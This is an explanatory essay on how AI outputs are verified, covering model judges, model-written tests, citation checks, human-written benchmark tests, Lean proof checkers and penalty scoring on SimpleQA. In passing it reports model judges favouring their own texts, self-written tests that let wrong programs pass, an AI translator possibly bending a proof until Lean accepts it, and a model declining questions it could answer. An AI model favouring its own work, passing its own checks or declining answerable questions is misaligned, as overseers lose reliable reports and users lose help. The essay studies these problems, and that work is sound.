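Comparing a model's answers with one another cannot expose a mistake that they all share. A verifier, which is anything that checks an answer after the model has produced it, can expose such a mistake unless it makes the same one. A second language model may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages, but a program that checks proofs is not trained on text, so it cannot pick up misconceptions that way.

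A developer with a verifier can also make use of randomness by sampling until an answer passes. How well this works depends on how many wrong answers get through. If a model solves a programming task on 20% of tries, and the verifier passes every right program and one in ten wrong ones, then out of 100 tries, 20 right programs and 8 wrong ones pass. The first program to pass is therefore right 71% of the time. More tries make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't raise the 71%. If the model makes the same mistake on every run, extra tries don't help, though a good verifier at least shows that no answer has passed.

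### A second model as judge

The cheapest verifier for ordinary prose is another language model, which reads the question and the answer and judges whether the answer is right. It is also the least independent, because the answer is never checked against anything outside a language model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recognised their own texts and scored them more favourably than human annotators did. This bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own output. Kalai and colleagues mention that model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

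Judges can do better when they have tools. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark whose 731 public tasks come from the history of real software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and read the project's files then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers, working five to a task, found 249.

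The agents seem to have raised few false alarms, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. But the agents were more lenient than the engineers, especially about tests that check too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither figure includes problems in the tasks that the filter let through.

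A judge can also give conflicting verdicts on the same answer, because sampling and rounding affect verdicts just as they affect answers. If a judge accepts a borderline answer 70% of the time, two of its verdicts will conflict 42% of the time. Taking the majority of several verdicts has the same limits as voting on answers. Human reviewers are inconsistent too. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have accepted only 68%.

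### Tests written by the same model

A verifier can check computer code by running it and comparing the results with the expected ones. This step doesn't rely on a language model's judgment, but somebody has to decide what the right results are, and coding agents often write their own tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if a model misunderstands a request, it can make the same mistake in both the program and the tests, and the program will then pass the tests despite being wrong.

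*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in a task about how materials harden under load. The model used the same misinterpretation in its program and in the expected results of its tests. Its own tests passed, but four of the five outside checks failed.

A model's tests can also be faulty even when its program is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write sets of tests from a specification alone. It then ran each set on a correct program written by people and on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request.

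| Model | Test sets that passed the correct program | Test sets that failed a wrong program | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

Ideal tests would score 100% in both percentage columns. Between 11% and 24% of the test sets could not run at all, which may explain some of the failures in the first column. Fable 5's tests seem to have rejected correct programs more often than wrong ones. But the figure for wrong programs comes from only seven projects, and the margin of error runs from 1% to 29%.

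*TestPrism* (2026) classified 286 failed attempts by models to write tests. In half, the test ran the relevant code but checked its result incorrectly. Another 35% left out the inputs that would have revealed a defect, and 15% had errors when run.

*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) found no benefit from having a different model write the tests. In that experiment, models repaired programs after a change in the software interface the programs relied on. The tests let through an average of 16.1% of the wrong repairs when the same model wrote the repairs and the tests, and 18.7% when another model wrote the tests. The test writer's skill seemed to matter more. GPT-5.6-luna wrote valid tests for 71 of 73 tasks, and Qwen3-8B for only 30.

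Different models also tend to share errors, so another model's tests may miss the same misreading.

### Checking an answer against its sources

When a chatbot searches the web, a reader or a program can compare its answer with the pages it cites. These pages come from outside the model, but the model chooses them, and a second model often makes the comparison. *Dr.Credit* (2026) has the second model split a claim into separate facts, keeping every name, number, date and condition, and look for direct support for each fact in the cited text alone. If a claim gives the year a company launched and the amount it raised, a page that mentions only the year supports only part of the claim.

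*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compared two "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report, with eight models that had ordinary web search. The agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, and the other models invented 4.8% of theirs. The paper suggests that errors may build up over many search steps.

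The two agents in this average differed widely, however. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent invented 13.3% of the addresses it cited, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which is below the average for ordinary search. Gemini's agent also cited almost three times as many addresses per question, so the average mostly reflects its results. A dead link does not prove that the address was invented. About 10% of the OpenAI agent's addresses failed to open, mostly because the pages no longer existed.

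*Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 112,000 answers from ten models and tried to download every page they cited, but could retrieve only 58% of the addresses. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors. A verifier that treated every page it couldn't read as a false citation would therefore wrongly flag many citations to real pages.

A page may also exist without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks whether a link works, whether the page is relevant and whether its facts agree with the answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that statements not supported by any page the chatbot retrieved were less factual than supported ones, and suggests that they came from the model's training. Missing support is therefore a useful warning, but a fully supported answer can still be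 wrong. For example, a web page with Arizona's old deadline for correcting a ballot signature would fully support the outdated answer that several chatbots gave.

### Tests written by people

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from real Python projects. Human developers had already fixed each problem and written tests for the fix, and a model's patch (its change to the code) has to pass those tests. Because the model did not write the tests, they are not affected by its misunderstanding of the request. But the developers wrote them to check one particular fix, and many wrong patches also pass.

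*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests in two stages. First, a model wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then a model wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed every test so far, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the original tests only tried text as a database password, so they accepted 25 patches that failed on other kinds of value, such as a whole number.

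Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, which may overstate the problem because models wrote the new tests and voted on which of the altered patches were faulty. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that stronger tests can reject valid alternatives. They cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed from the developers' own code. They also describe an early experiment on repairing the programming language PHP, in which people wrote the tests but the tests were still flawed because the patched software helped to judge them.

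In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four software maintainers reviewed patches written by models from 2024 and 2025. After an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would have accepted only about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected patches had bugs or broke other code. Others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests do not measure. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so they might have produced acceptable code if a maintainer had asked for corrections.

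In that study, the tests rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues where maintainers checked for this. People had screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that would reject valid patches. By contrast, OpenAI found that over-strict tests were one of the main problems in SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken in some way.

### Proof checkers

A proof covers every possible input, including those that nobody thought to test. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a program, called the kernel, to check every step. A proof that passes is valid whether a person wrote it or a model sampled it at random. Wrong guesses take time and computing power, but they cannot get into the finished proof.

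The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean.

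The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more substantial. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to use a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A model could learn such errors from the articles, and a judge trained on the same articles might accept them, but the kernel rejects a faulty step no matter how many respected sources contain it.

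However, the kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, since the proof then succeeds.

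About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's theorem means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. The author considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

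Readers can also assume too much when a paper comes with Lean code. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of which have theorems accompanied by Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a formal proof does not show that the written one is sound, because an AI system translating the argument into Lean may alter it until Lean accepts it. They found a mismatch between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. This is a reason to distrust the written argument, but the theorem still holds if its formal statement is right.

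They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this result concerns the hardest cases. According to Xena, a human expert in Lean can usually tell easily whether a formal statement matches the written one.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains how Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with the help of AI and published it in July 2026. A second, independently written checker also accepted it, because Kumar tested it with a week-old version of that checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

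Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). Using several checkers is like using a panel of models, but the checkers' errors are much less likely to coincide. The false disproof had to exploit two different bugs at once.

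### Scoring that rewards declining

Many questions have no test, source or proof to settle them. If a model is unsure of the answer, such as a birthday that was not in its training data, it can avoid an error only by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for "I don't know". WildBench's instructions could still lead a judge to give that reply 3 or 4 points out of 10, and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6. On the other nine benchmarks, declining scores no better than a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

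They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Examiners have long used such penalties for people, who know the rule before they start. Let t be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

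p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80%, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. Awarding 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions.

### Four models on SimpleQA

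Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in *Nature* with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four models answered the questions in the ordinary way and then under a second condition, in which each model produced two independent answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The next table shows the results for questions that did not mention a scoring rule. The shares of wrong and declined answers were calculated from the published scores with and without a 1-point penalty, so they may be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

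| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the check out.

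Between 13% (Gemini) and 37% (Claude) of the answers the models still gave were wrong. Repeatable errors, which pass any test of consistency, probably account for many of these. Others may be varying errors that happened to match, or pairs of differing answers that the model wrongly judged to be consistent.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the question. With a 1-point penalty for errors, this alone raised all four models' average scores. GPT-5's rose from 0.05 points per question to 0.18, and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the consistency check raised GPT-5's score further to 0.30 and Grok's to 0.26. When the models were told to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had evidently been declining some questions it could answer.

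Kalai and colleagues report that, once the rule was in the question, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and did not decline. The gain of 1 or 2 points at zero therefore doesn't show that a model can decline without losing points.

Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. In nearly every case, they declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

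### False alarms and unanswered questions

The same verifier becomes less useful as the model improves. Suppose it rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, 1,000 answers produce 420 rejections, of which 60 are false alarms. If the model is right 98% of the time, they produce 116 rejections, of which 98 are false alarms. Someone who has to investigate each rejection may reasonably start to ignore them, even though the verifier still catches 18 of the 20 errors.

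Two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, differ sharply in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA without a stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini declined almost none, answering 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. It therefore scores higher on ordinary accuracy despite making many more errors. When the instructions asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by 56, so declining had lost it roughly one right answer for every ten wrong ones it avoided.

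That trade is excellent for somebody who needs to know how many people a lift can carry, but less good for somebody who wants suggestions to look up. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify how confident a model should be, so a company has to choose one threshold for everyone or let the model infer what is at stake.

Checking can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it. The company had to lend the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

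No amount of computing power provides a comparable check for an essay, a business plan or a forecast. A program can look up the dates and quotations in an essay, but it cannot test the argument, and a forecast can be checked only after the event. A person usually has to do the checking, and may be less careful with an AI system's help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in it.
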